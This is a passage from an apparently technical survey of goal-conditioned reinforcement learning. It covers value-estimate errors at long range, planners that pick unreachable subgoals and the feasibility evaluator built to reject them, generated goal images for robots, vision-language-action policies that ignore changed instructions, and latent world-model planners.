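These tests wouldn't reveal that LAN can represent a one-way door only by giving some states a nonzero distance to themselves. A correct value function gives every state a distance of 0 to itself. If LAN does this everywhere, its two encoders must produce identical outputs, so the distance from s to g equals the distance from g to s. The mazes in the paper's benchmark have no one-way doors, and the paper doesn't report results for the teleport maze.

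### From values to step counts

A map of values can also make distant errors look smaller than they are. Inverting the formula V = γ^d gives the step count:

d = log V / log γ

At long range, a tiny change in V corresponds to many steps. With γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in V has these effects:

| True steps | True value | Steps if V is 0.01 too high | Steps if V is 0.01 too low |
|---|---|---|---|
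| 10 | 0.904 | 9 | 11 |
| 100 | 0.366 | 97 | 103 |
| 300 | 0.049 | 282 | 323 |
| 450 | 0.011 | 385 | 702 |
| 500 | 0.007 | 408 | no finite answer |

On a color map, an error of 0.01 would be nearly invisible at every distance, but it changes the step count by about one step at a distance of 10 steps and by as much as 252 at 450.

Raising γ to 0.999 makes distance estimates more accurate for distant goals but less accurate for nearby ones. If the error in the value estimate stayed at 0.01, a goal 500 steps away would be estimated at 484 to 517 steps, but a goal ten steps away could be estimated at anything from 0 to 20. Plain networks lose the correct ordering of values as γ approaches 1, which suggests that the error wouldn't stay that small.

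Many offline methods use a reward of −1 per step, which makes the formula d = log(1 + (1 − γ)V) / log γ. Opryshko and colleagues use it to turn learned values into distances for a planner. The distance becomes infinite when V reaches its minimum, so they keep V at least 0.001 above that minimum. At γ = 0.99, this caps the distance at about 1,146 steps. An estimate at the cap can mean that the goal is very distant, that it is unreachable, or that the network made an error.

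### Short distances and long ones

Opryshko and colleagues checked whether the converted distances are consistent with one another by testing the triangle inequality on a million random triples of recorded states. For HIQL and GCIQL (a related method without subgoals), violations averaged 575 to 588 steps. Among triples whose distances were all below a threshold (12 or 24 steps in most experiments), violations averaged 1.2 to 3.1 steps.

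Part of this contrast is automatic, because three distances below 24 steps can't violate the inequality by more than 24. Violations were also more common at short range, at 8% to 13% of triples compared with 0.2% to 6% overall. The test measures whether the distances are consistent with each other, which doesn't show that they are accurate. QRL's violations were close to zero at every range because its network guarantees this whether or not the distances are right.

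The planner's results provide better evidence. It picks 4,000 recorded states, connects them by their learned distances, and searches for the shortest route to the goal. It then gives the policy a subgoal partway along the route. With raw distances, the search would be prone to false shortcuts, the "wormholes" described earlier, so the planner counts a hop of x steps as x × 1000^(x/τ) steps when x exceeds a threshold τ. With τ = 12, a single 24-step hop counts as 24 million steps, while four 6-step hops count as 24. The search therefore uses long hops only when it can't find a chain of short ones.

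The planner's success depends on the range over which it relies on the distances. For the ant in the giant maze with short recordings, it reached 79% with a threshold of 12 steps and subgoals up to 24 steps ahead. With a threshold of 48 and subgoals up to 96 steps ahead, success fell to 1%, no better than HIQL without the planner. The humanoid's success instead rose from 52% to 77% between the same two settings. Subgoals farther ahead are also harder for the policy to reach, so this experiment can't separate errors in the distances from limits in the policy.

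Removing long hops entirely also failed. The ant's success rate fell from 79% to 2% because, in 99% of episodes, the remaining hops didn't connect the start to the goal. Opryshko and colleagues attribute this to noisy values, which suggests some learned distances are too long and others too short.

Short-range reliability doesn't show that the network has learned the layout of the maze. The researchers also ran the planner with the straight-line distance between body positions, which ignores walls entirely:

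| Giant maze, short recordings | HIQL alone | Planner with learned distances | Planner with straight-line distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dot | 0% | 81% | 83% |
| Ant | 1% | 79% | 60% |
| Humanoid | 4% | 78% | 73% |

Learned distances clearly helped the ant but made little difference for the other two bodies. Walls seldom separate states that are only a few steps apart, so a network that wrongly treats states on opposite sides of a wall as close can still give usable distances over that range. The error causes problems when the planner or policy compares states that are farther apart.

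### Regions without data

Nearly all of these maps show mazes, because value estimates can be drawn as colors on a maze's floor plan. A flat map for the ant shows only two of the 29 numbers in its state, so readers can't tell from it whether the value estimates are sensible when the ant has fallen over. Kang, Kim and Oh show maps for only four goals in one dataset.

The recordings in these mazes also cover the corridors, so a leak is a wrong generalization between states that the network has seen. A network that confuses straight-line distance with walking distance would probably make the same error in a room that no recording enters, but that is an inference from errors on states in the training data. A direct test would be to remove every recording that enters one room, retrain, and compare the values there with true step counts. Goals that match no state need a different experiment, since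 a map contains only real states.

Robot-arm tasks have no floor plan on which to map values, so Opryshko and colleagues plot each recorded state by its learned distance from the start and its learned distance to the goal. In the mazes, the states form a connected band between start and goal. In the arm tasks, they cluster far from both, and the planner raises the success rate by at most 2 percentage points. The researchers conclude that the test goals lie outside the main body of data, with few or no recorded states in between.

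However, the distances in the plot come from the value function, so an error in that function could produce the same gap. In the scene task, the plain value-learning agent succeeds about half the time, with or without the planner, while LAVL reaches 88% from the same recordings. The recordings therefore contain more of the route than the plain agent's values reflect, and at least part of the apparent gap comes from errors in those values.

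## Experiments with goals that cannot be reached

Every goal on the previous section's maps could be reached, so a wrong value was only an error about the length of the route. Unreachable goals are a harder test, and researchers can run it only where they know exactly what the agent can reach. Zhao and colleagues designed the sword-and-shield game from the first section for this purpose. It is small enough for a program to compute the true number of steps between any two states.

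### The sword, the shield and the monster

The game is played on a 12 by 12 grid. The agent moves one cell at a time, and stepping into any of the randomly placed lava cells ends the episode. A sword and a shield lie somewhere on the grid, and the agent picks up each one by stepping on its cell. It earns the game's only reward by reaching a monster while holding both. If it arrives without them, the episode ends. Every layout has at least one safe route to the reward.

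A state includes what the agent holds as well as where it stands. Because the agent can't put an item down, some groups of states close behind it:

| The agent now holds | Can reach "neither" | Can reach "sword only" | Can reach "shield only" | Can reach "both" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Sword only | no | yes | no | yes |
| Shield only | no | no | yes | yes |
| Both | no | no | no | yes |

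Seven of the sixteen combinations are closed. Zhao and colleagues sort the targets an agent might pursue into three classes:

- A G.0 target is a real state that some policy can reach from the agent's current state.
- A G.1 target is an impossible goal, one that matches no state of the game.
- A G.2 target is a cut-off goal, real but out of reach from the agent's current state.

A filter can't identify a G.2 target from the target alone, because whether it is reachable depends on the agent's current state. For example, a picture of the agent standing empty-handed beside the shield is G.0 at the start of an episode and G.2 once the agent holds the sword. A G.1 target is unreachable from every state, so a filter that used only the picture could in principle detect it.

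### How a plan comes to run through an unreachable target

The task in these experiments, defeating the monster, is always achievable. The unreachable goals come from the agent's planner, which breaks a long trip into shorter ones. A generator network proposes imagined observations as targets, an estimator network predicts how far apart they are, and a goal-conditioned policy tries to reach the target the planner selects. Zhao and colleagues tested two planners that use these parts differently.

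Skipper generates a batch of candidate states and builds a small graph connecting them to one another and to the agent's current state. It labels each connection with an estimated reward and discount, computes the best path through the graph, and gives the policy a candidate on that path as its goal. If the policy fails to reach that candidate, the others are still available.

LEAP searches over whole chains of subgoals. It samples 512 chains, scores them by estimated distance, and samples new chains that resemble the best ones, for ten rounds. The policy then heads for the first subgoal of the best chain. A single unreachable subgoal makes the whole chain unusable, and LEAP does not keep an alternative chain.

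In an invented example, the agent is 18 steps from the monster by way of real waypoints. With γ = 0.9, that plan is worth 0.15. The generator also proposes a cell ringed by lava. The estimator has never trained on such a target and estimates that it is two steps from the agent and three from the monster. The plan through that cell seems to take five steps and be worth 0.59, so either planner would prefer it.

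Zhao and colleagues show plans like this for both classes. The estimator placed the unreachable targets close to every other state, so the planner used them as shortcuts to the distant monster. In the G.2 case, the agent already held both items, but the target it chose showed it holding neither. A planner looks for the shortest plan, so it favors the targets whose distances the estimator underestimates most. The corridor agent made the same mistake when it took the highest estimate over untried actions.

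A few unreachable targets are enough to cause trouble. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, 2025), a doctoral thesis that extends the paper, reports that around 3% of the generated targets in this game were G.1 and around 5% were G.2. A Skipper graph for this game has about 24 candidates. If each had an independent 8% chance of being unreachable, 86% of the graphs would contain at least one. Skipper discards candidates that its estimator rates as unreachable, but this doesn't help when the estimator wrongly rates an unreachable candidate as reachable.

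These rates depend on how the generator is trained. A generator trained only on later states from the same trajectory proposed G.2 targets significantly less often than one trained on any state in the episode, because training on any state also teaches the generator to propose situations the agent has left behind. None of the training methods Zhao and colleagues tried eliminated G.1 targets.

### What same-episode relabeling leaves out

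Relabeling with later states as goals gives only examples of success. A common variant also uses earlier states from the same episode, which adds some examples of failure. If the agent picks up the sword at step 10, the variant can pair the state at step 20 with a goal from step 5 that the agent can no longer reach.

It still misses many G.2 targets. An agent that takes the sword first and the shield second never passes through a state with the shield alone, so its episode provides no evidence that holding the sword makes those states unreachable. Training episodes also start all over the grid, amid dense lava, and last at most 128 steps, so each covers only a small part of the game. No episode contains a G.1 target.

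### The feasibility evaluator

Zhao and colleagues expect any network that can generate new states to generate some false ones. So they add another network, the feasibility evaluator, to assess the generator's targets, rather than trying to fix the generator.

The evaluator outputs a probability for each number of steps from 1 to 16, instead of a single distance. The last entry also covers longer trips and trips that never reach the goal. The chance of arriving within five steps is the sum of the first five entries.

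It learns from single recorded moves. If the agent moved from state s to state s′, the number of steps D from s to a target g should be one more than the number from s′:

D(s, g) ← 1 + D(s′, g)

There are two exceptions. D(s′, g) is 0 if s′ meets the target, and infinite if s′ ends the episode without meeting it, as lava does.

For a reachable target, all the other estimates build on the 0 at the target. The cell next to it settles at 1, the cell before that at 2, and so on. For an impossible target, no update uses that 0, because no recorded move arrives there. Suppose the network starts with an estimate of 3 steps from every cell. Each round of updates adds 1 to every estimate, so after 13 rounds they all reach the limit of 16. The same happens with a G.2 target, because a state that can't reach the target leads only to other states that can't reach it.

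The update works only on targets that appear in training, so the evaluator draws them from three sources:

1. Half come from the same episode, which gives accurate distances to nearby targets.
2. A quarter come from other episodes in the same layout. An old episode in which the agent took the shield first can supply the shield-only states that a sword-first episode lacks.
3. A quarter come from the generator itself at the moment of training. Only this source contains G.1 targets.

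When the evaluator rates a target as unreachable, Skipper's estimated discount for reaching it falls to 0, which disconnects the target from the agent in the graph. In LEAP, a chain that contains the target becomes too long to be selected.

One kind of error remains, in the estimated distance from a G.1 target to anything else. The network never trains on these distances because no recorded move starts in an impossible state. In the example, the estimate of three steps from the lava-ringed cell to the monster would still be wrong. But every plan starts in a real state, so it can reach an impossible target only through a connection that the evaluator has learned to cut.

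The update can also reject reachable targets, because a real state that no trajectory has entered has no anchor either. Training on random goals similarly gave cell 9 a value of 0 even in the open corridor. This weakness doesn't show in the sword game, where the agent keeps collecting experience and starts its training episodes everywhere on the grid. If the evaluator were trained on a fixed dataset with no trajectories into the east wing, it would learn to reject targets there. The distances also depend on the agent's current policy, so a target that this policy isn't skilled enough to reach looks the same as one that no policy could reach.

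### Errors and success in new layouts

In each run, Zhao and colleagues trained the agent on 50 layouts for 1.5 million moves, then tested it on 80 new layouts, 20 at each of four lava densities, some lower and some higher than in training. The agent started each test empty-handed on the side of the grid farthest from the monster. The researchers repeated every experiment with 20 random seeds. For LEAP, they shrank the game to 8 by 8 cells because LEAP failed too often on the larger grid for them to analyze its failures.

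A second game, RandDistShift, gives the agent both items from the start. It has no G.2 targets, so any unreachable target in it is G.1.

The researchers measured the error in the estimated distances, how often the planner selected an unreachable target, and success in the new layouts. They present the results as training curves, which show the order of the methods more clearly than the size of the differences between them. Adding the evaluator to Skipper significantly reduced the errors for both G.1 and G.2 targets. Skipper then selected these targets much less often, and its success in new layouts rose.

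In the first version of the paper, Zhao and colleagues trained Skipper's own estimator on one source of targets at a time, which shows what each contributes:

| Targets used in training | Estimates that were good | Estimates that were poor | Success in new layouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same episode only | Nearby reachable targets | G.1 and G.2 targets | Mediocre |
| Other episodes only | Distant reachable targets and G.2 targets | Nearby reachable targets | Lowest |
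| Generated only | G.1 targets | Reachable targets and G.2 targets | Poor |
| Mixtures with same-episode targets | Near and far reachable targets | Depends on the mixture | Best |

The estimator trained only on generated targets rejected impossible targets well, but planning with it still went badly because it misjudged ordinary trips. Rejecting impossible targets helps only if the estimator is also accurate at short range, so half of the training mixture comes from the same episode.

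The best mixture of targets depended on the game. For Skipper in the sword game, an even split between targets from the same episode and targets from other episodes worked best, since G.2 targets caused most of the problems. In RandDistShift, an even split between same-episode and generated targets worked best, though plain Skipper already did well there. LEAP gained far more from the remedy in RandDistShift than in the sword game.

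In the sword game, LEAP succeeded most often with the mixture of same-episode and generated targets, even though the mixtures with other-episode targets were better at avoiding G.2 subgoals. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the generated targets, most of which are reachable, also made the ordinary distance estimates more accurate. The gains in success therefore come from both better subgoal rejection and better distance estimates, and the experiments don't separate the two effects.

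Zhao and colleagues also used the evaluator to filter the updates that train a value function. Dyna, a classic method, learns a model that predicts the next state and trains its value function on simulated moves as well as real ones. If the model predicts a state that can't follow from the current one, Dyna wrongly uses that state's value to update the current state's value. Zhao and colleagues canceled any simulated update whose next state had, by the evaluator's estimate, less than a 5% chance of being one step away. With this filter, Dyna did significantly better on the training layouts of both games.

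### Kinds of unreachable target it never trained on

In the thesis, Zhao hopes that the evaluator will recognize unreachable targets in new situations "with consistent dynamics" by learning the patterns they share. The results in new layouts support a weaker version of this. The lava was in different places, but a cell surrounded by lava still looks like one, and a target state without an item the agent already holds is still unreachable.

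Recognizing a whole class of targets that was missing from training is harder. The closest test is the mixture without generated targets, which gives the estimator no G.1 targets. Zhao and colleagues found that training on targets from other episodes clearly reduced errors on G.1 targets in some experiments. They had not designed it to do this, and they attribute the effect to generalization from more varied data. But the errors on G.1 targets kept shrinking as the share of generated targets grew, so the transfer was only partial. The estimator trained only on generated targets did poorly on G.2 targets, but it also saw few ordinary targets, which may explain part of the result.

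I expect the evaluator to do even worse when the goal comes from outside the agent, because its G.1 examples are the mistakes of one particular generator. A user may supply a goal that the generator never would, such as a picture with two agents or coordinates inside a wall. If the game added a helmet that the agent could put on but not remove, the evaluator's earlier training would not have taught it which states become unreachable once the helmet is on. Holding out one type of impossible target from the generated quarter, then testing on that type alone, would measure this directly.

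The results are also limited because the evaluator's scale stops at 16 steps, while a walk between opposite corners of the 12 by 12 grid takes at least 22. The evaluator can therefore give the same output for a distant but reachable target as for an impossible one. This does little harm to a planner that moves between nearby waypoints, but the output shows only whether a target is within about 15 steps.

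The evaluator also needs a rule for when a state meets a target. In the main experiments, only an exact match counted. Zhao and colleagues then tried a looser rule that accepted any state within one step, so that a target covers up to five states, and the evaluator still significantly reduced the errors. They prove that such a target is unreachable only if every state in it is unreachable. With continuous or learned representations, two states almost never match exactly, so someone has to choose a tolerance. Zhao and colleagues worked out such a rule for DreamerV2, an agent that plans in a learned representation, using a distance scaled to how much each feature normally varies, but they lacked the computing power to produce results with it.

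### Exact values and learned ones

An exact value function wouldn't need an evaluator, as Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) prove in *SUN*. (They are a different group from the Yang and colleagues who built the robot benchmark.) Their agent explores by choosing its own goals from states it has already visited. It gives each goal a score:

score = V(s, g) / n

where n is the number of times the agent has visited g. The score is high for a goal that is both within reach and rarely visited.

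The theorem covers goals that no policy available to the agent can reach. The true value and the score of such a goal are both exactly 0, however novel the goal is. This follows almost directly from the definition and assumes that the agent has the true values.

A small error in a learned value can cause an unreachable goal to be selected. Suppose each goal's score is its value divided by its number of past visits, and the goal with the highest score is selected. A reachable goal with a value of 0.4 and four visits scores 0.1. A tile in a sealed room, visited once in an earlier episode that started there, should score 0. If the network gives it a value of 0.15, it scores 0.15 and is selected instead of the reachable goal.

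The paper's second guarantee, that the chance of arriving within n steps is at least V − γ^(n+1), is misleading in the same circumstances. With γ = 0.9, a value of 0.5 implies at least a 39% chance of arriving within 20 steps. If the goal is behind a locked door and the 0.5 is an overestimate, the true chance is 0.

Yang, Mustafin and colleagues tested learned values in two grid worlds where they knew which goals were reachable. In one, the agent starts in one of several isolated rooms. In the other, it can wander into a room that it can't leave. An agent that chose goals by novelty alone picked unreachable ones about eight times as often as an agent that also used learned values. Agents that used both picked few unreachable goals, mostly early in training.

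Using learned values, the agent therefore rejected most cut-off goals but not all. The conditions were favorable, since the agent was training online and could correct its estimates from failed attempts. All of its goals were states it had visited, so every unreachable goal was a G.2 goal, and the experiment provides no evidence about G.1 goals.

### What the agents did on the way

Zhao and colleagues mainly count how often the planner selects an unreachable target and how often the agent completes the task. Yang, Mustafin and colleagues mainly measure goal choices and how widely and evenly the agent explores. Both groups describe some of how the agent moves once it has an unreachable goal, but only in passing.

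In an illustration from *SUN*, an agent sets out for a tile in a room it can't enter and stops partway. This is an orderly failure by the standard of the first section. *SUN* also warns that an agent that commits to such a goal for a whole episode may not explore at all. Letting the agent choose a new goal at every step avoids this, but while the value estimates are still changing, the chosen goal can also change at every step, and the agent then acts almost at random. Zhao describes agents pursuing infeasible targets as often acting erratically, which is closer to senseless failure.

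Yang, Mustafin and colleagues use the value function to decide when the agent should give up on a goal. In an environment without randomness, the true value of a goal never falls while the agent is moving toward it. Their agent therefore drops its goal when the estimated value falls below the estimate for the state where it chose the goal. This rule abandoned bad goals without constant switching, and the rate of switching fell to zero as the agent learned to reach the goals it chose. But the rule doesn't trigger if the agent stalls in the state where it chose the goal, because the two estimates are then the same.

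The third behavior one might expect, especially for G.2 targets, is going to a near match. Suppose the agent holds both items and its target shows it empty-handed in a cell three steps away. A policy that relies mostly on position would walk to that cell and wait there, but the target would never count as reached because the items would not match. This is my prediction, not a reported result. It would be easy to check in the sword game, because the experimenter could give the policy cut-off targets directly, without a planner, and record whether it ends up in the matching cell, stops elsewhere, or keeps moving until time runs out.

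## Robot studies with unfamiliar and generated goal images

Robot experiments differ from the maze and grid studies in that the goal is usually a camera image, the objects are real, and the recordings contain many failed attempts. But researchers don't have the exact distances that made the sword game so informative. No program can compute how many steps it would take to get from a cluttered table to the tidy one in a picture, or whether it can be done at all, so it is often unclear why an attempt failed. Trials are also slow, so researchers usually run only a few dozen per task. If a robot succeeds in 33 of 50 trials, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 78%. Several of the studies below use simulated robots with camera images, which allows more trials.

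### Learning from old robot recordings

In *Actionable Models*, Chebotar, Hausman and colleagues (2021) trained one policy on more than 800,000 recorded episodes, equivalent to over six months of continuous work by seven robot arms. The episodes came from earlier policies that were learning 12 grasping and placing tasks without using goal images. Those policies succeeded between 5% and 55% of the time, depending on the task. The new policy received the current camera image and a goal image, and used Q-learning to estimate the chance that each possible action would lead to the goal.

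Hindsight relabeling alone had a 0% success rate on the real robots. Relabeled data contain only successes, and a network can fit them by rating all actions highly. Another version also paired recordings with random goals and labeled those pairs as failures. In simulation, it learned only the simplest of four tasks. A random goal from such a large dataset may show a different scene, so it teaches the network little about which action to take in the current one.

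Chebotar and colleagues instead created failures by changing the action:

1. Take a recorded state and action, with a goal that the robot later reached, and train the network to rate that action highly.
2. Draw other actions at random for the same state and goal, and discard any that are too close to the recorded one.
3. Pick one of the remaining actions, with a probability proportional to e raised to its current rating.
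4. Train the network to rate that action 0.

The third step mildly favors overrated actions. An action rated 0.9 is about 2.2 times as likely to be picked as one rated 0.1. The fourth step assumes that any unrecorded action leads away from the goal unless some recording shows a recovery. This is often false for a robot arm, which can usually correct a small detour, but the assumption keeps untested actions from being rated highly.

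The method also uses goal chaining to stitch recordings together. Suppose one recording ends with a banana in the gripper, and another starts there and ends with the banana on a plate. Goal chaining pairs the first recording with the image of the banana on the plate, and labels the pair with the network's own rating of that goal at the recording's last step. Training on the second recording raises that rating, and the increase spreads back to the start of the first. If no recording leads from the end of the first to the goal, the pessimistic training should pull the rating toward 0. As in the corridor example, a reachable goal can therefore get a low rating just because no recording leads to it.

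*Actionable Models* reports success rates of 92% for grasping the object in the goal image, 74% for rearranging objects, and 66% for placing an object in a container, with 50 trials per skill. Without goal chaining, the success rate for container placing fell to 8%.

These figures are weak evidence of how the policy handles unfamiliar goals. The researchers made each goal image by arranging the objects, photographing them and then moving them away, so every goal was reachable and came from the scene in front of the robot. The researchers also show the policy handling objects that were missing from the training data, including silverware, a towel and a rubber cord, but give no success rate for them.

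#### Does this conflict with the simulation results?

In the held-out-region experiments, the pessimistic method CQL reached fewer unfamiliar goals than weighted imitation, whereas pessimism was essential on Chebotar and colleagues' robots. These results are compatible because the studies compared pessimism with different alternatives. Chebotar and colleagues' method beat both plain imitation and Q-learning without pessimism, but they did not test weighted imitation. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, CQL also beat plain imitation and Q-learning without pessimism, on both familiar and held-out goals, but weighted imitation outperformed it.

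The amount of data probably matters too. In the point-reaching task, pessimism hurt performance most with ten clean trajectories and much less with fifty noisy ones. Chebotar and colleagues had hundreds of thousands of varied episodes, so their data would have been missing fewer useful actions. Measuring how much pessimism hurts performance on a real robot would require testing both kinds of method on held-out objects or table regions and comparing their success rates.

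### Subgoals from an image generator

People usually instruct robots in words, and some systems turn those words into goal images. *Zero-Shot Robotic Manipulation with Pretrained Image-Editing Diffusion Models* (2023) introduces one such system, SuSIE. Given the camera image and an instruction such as "put the pepper in the bowl", an image editor draws the scene as it should look shortly afterward. A goal-conditioned policy tries to reach that picture, and then the cycle repeats. The editor has learned from video as well as robot data, so it can propose subgoals for objects the policy has never handled. It can also draw scenes that are impossible or irrelevant, as the generator did in the sword game.

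Hatch, Balakrishna and colleagues (2024), in *GHIL-Glue*, identified two ways in which generated goal images mislead the policy. First, the generator can produce an off-task subgoal, which shows a plausible scene that doesn't advance the instruction. In one example, a robot was carrying a pepper toward a bowl when it received an off-task subgoal, and it dithered and dropped the pepper. One bad subgoal can lead to more, because the generator bases the next one on wherever the robot ends up. Second, generated images can contain visual artifacts, such as odd colors, blur or distorted shapes. The policy was trained on real photographs of goals, so a generated image can be out of distribution even when it shows the right scene.

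To filter out off-task subgoals, Hatch and colleagues generated four to eight candidates and kept the one that a classifier rated most likely to advance the instruction. The classifier trained on pairs of images from successful recordings and three kinds of wrong example: a mismatched instruction, a goal image from elsewhere, and a pair in reverse order. All of these images were real, so the classifier never trained on an impossible scene. It also scores progress on the instruction, not whether the policy can reach the subgoal. Hatch and colleagues suggest using a goal-conditioned value function to estimate reachability, but the value errors described in earlier sections would then affect the filter.

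Researchers commonly train robot policies on randomly cropped and recolored images, applying the same changes to the current image and the goal. To deal with artifacts in generated goal images, Hatch and colleagues instead changed the two images independently, so that the policy learned to handle a goal whose colors don't match the camera's.

Both remedies were tested on CALVIN, a simulated desk with 34 tasks, in an environment not used in training. The table shows the average number of tasks completed in a row, out of five. UniPi generates a short video instead of a single image.

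| Version | SuSIE | UniPi |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.94 | 1.02 |
| Filtering only | 2.96 | 1.36 |
| Independent image changes only | 3.51 | 1.10 |
| Both | 3.69 | 1.56 |

Filtering alone barely improved SuSIE, whose policy compares a camera image with a generated one. Choosing a better subgoal apparently doesn't help if the policy can't interpret the image. UniPi's controller compares two generated frames, so their colors and artifacts already match, and most of its improvement came from filtering.

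On a real robot arm with unfamiliar scenes and objects, SuSIE succeeded in 65 of 120 trials, and the version with both remedies succeeded in 84. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But 9 of the 19 additional successes came from one task, putting toy sushi on a towel, and the robot trials didn't test the two remedies separately.

#### Which flaws in a goal image matter

In *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, Chatterjee, Shrirao and colleagues (2026) kept two policies fixed and changed only the source of their goal images. On CALVIN, a policy's success depended mainly on whether the generated images showed the right object moved to the right place. Across nine generators, the rank correlation between these qualities and success was 0.88 to 0.95. The correlation with photorealism was 0.25 for one policy and 0.07 for the other.

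Poor goal images can make a policy perform worse than it does with no goal image. GR-MG, one of the policies, takes both a written instruction and a goal image. It completed 59.0% of single-step tasks from the instruction alone, 55.8% with SuSIE's images added, and between 50% and 52% with images from two general-purpose editors. Images from the best generator, which first marks where the objects are and where they should end up, raised the success rate to 73.1%, close to the 73.6% achieved with real images of the finished task.

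The comparison is somewhat unfair to SuSIE, which normally generates a new subgoal every 20 steps but here generated a single image for each task. The other policy, from *GHIL-Glue*, reached only 39.0% even with real goal images, probably in part because it had trained on nearer subgoals. All of these tests were in simulation.

### When the goal changes and the behavior does not

Some robot policies fail because they hardly respond to the goal at all, unlike a policy that follows a badly generated subgoal. A policy that ignores its goal would do much the same thing for any goal in that scene, whereas one that misjudges its goal acts on a wrong estimate of where the goal is or how to reach it. Changing the goal while keeping the scene fixed can distinguish these two errors, which success rates alone can't do.

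Most of the evidence comes from vision-language-action models (VLAs), which take camera images and a written instruction, so the goal in these tests is a sentence. In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied VLAs that score above 90% on LIBERO, a popular set of simulated tabletop tasks. They told a policy to put the salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle. The arm still reached to where the bottle usually stood and closed its gripper. When they left the bottle in place but replaced the instruction with "fdsgfdsgsd", the arm still picked up the salad dressing.

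In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens when the new goal is achievable. They kept LIBERO's scenes and gave the policies new instructions, such as picking up an object that had only been in the background during training. They also ran the original tasks with no instruction.

| Model | Completed the new task | Completed the trained task instead | Success on original tasks with no instruction |
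|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 0.4% | 78.6% | 69.1% |
| π0 | 9.6% | 45.0% | 18.5% |
| π0.5 | 13.2% | 60.9% | 51.7% |

Fang and colleagues attribute this to training data in which each scene comes with only a few tasks. If a scene always goes with one task, the policy can tell the task from the picture and doesn't need the instruction. Ghugare and colleagues' small transformers learned a similar shortcut when they stepped up whatever the goal was. Results on one group of LIBERO tasks support the explanation. All the tasks in that group share the same scene, and no model exceeded about 10% on them without an instruction.

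The researchers' remedy amplifies the instruction's effect without retraining the VLA. It computes one action with the instruction and one without, then multiplies the difference. Suppose the arm would move 10 cm left without the instruction and 6 cm left with it. Tripling the 4 cm difference makes the arm move 2 cm right. When a separately trained policy supplied the action without an instruction, π0.5's success rate on the new tasks rose from 13.2% to 21.7%. Because the method can only amplify an existing effect, π0.5 must have been using the instruction to some extent.

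Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories*, studied how π0.5 responds to a changed instruction or scene. They labeled 381 attempts by hand. The robot repeated the original task in 52% of attempts, carried out a different task it had been trained on in 15%, followed the changed requirement at least approximately in 27%, and made no coherent movement in 4%.

The 15% are hard to explain if the policy ignores its goal. The instruction seems to select a familiar task, sometimes the wrong one, and camera images then guide the movement. When Chen and colleagues moved a target object by 10 cm, the arm usually followed it. When they also swapped the objects' positions, in all nine attempts the arm followed whichever object now stood in the original target's place. These failures are more orderly than those in the first section, and a user could easily mistake them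 for competence.

Recording more of the same behavior didn't close the gap. Chen and colleagues added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires different movements in visibly different scenes, so the instruction alone no longer determines the action. They also trained on each demonstration together with its counterpart. On a real robot arm, success with objects in new positions rose from 3 of 40 trials to 35 of 40, with the same number of demonstrations. Lowering the values of unseen actions would not address this problem, because the policies imitate recorded actions rather than choosing actions by value.

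*DeRail* (2026) describes similar behavior in another policy, which smoothly grasped the wrong object after researchers changed its instruction. When they interfered with its vision instead, the gripper drifted without clear purpose.

Policies that take goal images can change their behavior when the image changes. *Open-HumanWAM* (2026) shows a robot putting a bottle on the table in front of a green block or on top of a purple one, depending only on the goal image, without further training on the task. Its results also suggest that the robot can infer the arrangement when the goal image shows human hands in place of the robot's gripper. These are illustrated examples of achievable goals, so they don't show how often the policy follows its goal image or what it would do with a picture of an arrangement it couldn't build.

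## Tests of planners that minimize distance to a goal embedding

Some agents accept a goal image without a policy trained on goals. They learn to predict the outcomes of their actions, then search for actions whose predicted outcome resembles the goal image. The predictions are embeddings rather than images, so researchers call the predictor a latent world model. Examples include DINO-WM, V-JEPA 2-AC and LeWorldModel (LeWM). Most of the tests below use LeWM, which is small enough to train on one GPU in a few hours.

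### How the planner chooses its actions

LeWM has two networks. The encoder turns a camera image into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers. The predictor takes the most recent embeddings and actions and predicts the next embedding. Both networks train on recorded trajectories without being given a goal.

To act, the planner uses the cross-entropy method (CEM), a search that samples many candidates and then concentrates on the best ones. With the settings that You, Tao and colleagues (2026) used in *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, one decision works as follows:

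1. Encode the current image and the goal image.
2. Draw 300 random action sequences, each 25 actions long.
3. Run the predictor five times for each sequence, because one prediction covers five actions. This gives a predicted embedding for the end of the sequence.
4. Score each sequence by the squared distance between that embedding and the goal embedding.
5. Keep the 30 sequences with the lowest scores and draw 300 new ones that resemble them.
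6. After 30 rounds, carry out the average of the 30 best sequences, take a new image and start again.

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers, with the agent at (0, 0) and the goal at (3, 4). Doing nothing scores 3² + 4² = 25. An action sequence predicted to end at (1, 1) scores 13, and one predicted to end at (3, 1) scores 9, so the next round draws more sequences like the second.

Nguyen, Xu and Huang (2026) report in *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* that one decision requires 9,000 candidate sequences and 45,000 runs of the predictor. Among other planners, V-JEPA 2-AC adds up absolute differences instead of squared ones, and some carry out only the first action or block of actions before searching again.

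The goal enters only through the score, which serves the same purpose as a value function in goal-conditioned learning. The planner therefore avoids the shortage of failure examples that hindsight relabeling creates in training data. A recording of an agent bumping into a wall is a good training example for the predictor, whatever the agent was trying to reach.

An unfamiliar goal can still cause errors in three places:

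- The encoder may give an unfamiliar goal image an embedding that lies close to those of unrelated situations.
- The predictor may be wrong about situations on the way to the goal that the recordings don't contain.
- The distance may be small between situations that are many steps apart, much as value functions overgeneralize across walls.

### Recordings without door crossings

Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, compared a planner of this kind, PLDM, with five other methods on 23 datasets from two simulated navigation tasks. PLDM adds up the unsquared distance to the goal over all predicted steps and uses MPPI, another sampling search, instead of CEM.

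Four of the other five methods are goal-conditioned and appeared in earlier sections: behavioral cloning (GCBC), contrastive RL (CRL), and the value-learning methods GCIQL and HIQL. The fifth, HILP, learns an embedding in which distance is proportional to the number of steps between two states, and trains a policy to move in any requested direction in that embedding. It can then reach a goal by moving toward the goal's embedding.

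In the main task, a dot must travel between two rooms through a single doorway within 200 steps. In the standard dataset, about 35% of trajectories pass through the doorway. In a second dataset of the same size, every trajectory stays in one room.

| Method | Success with crossings | Success without crossings | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
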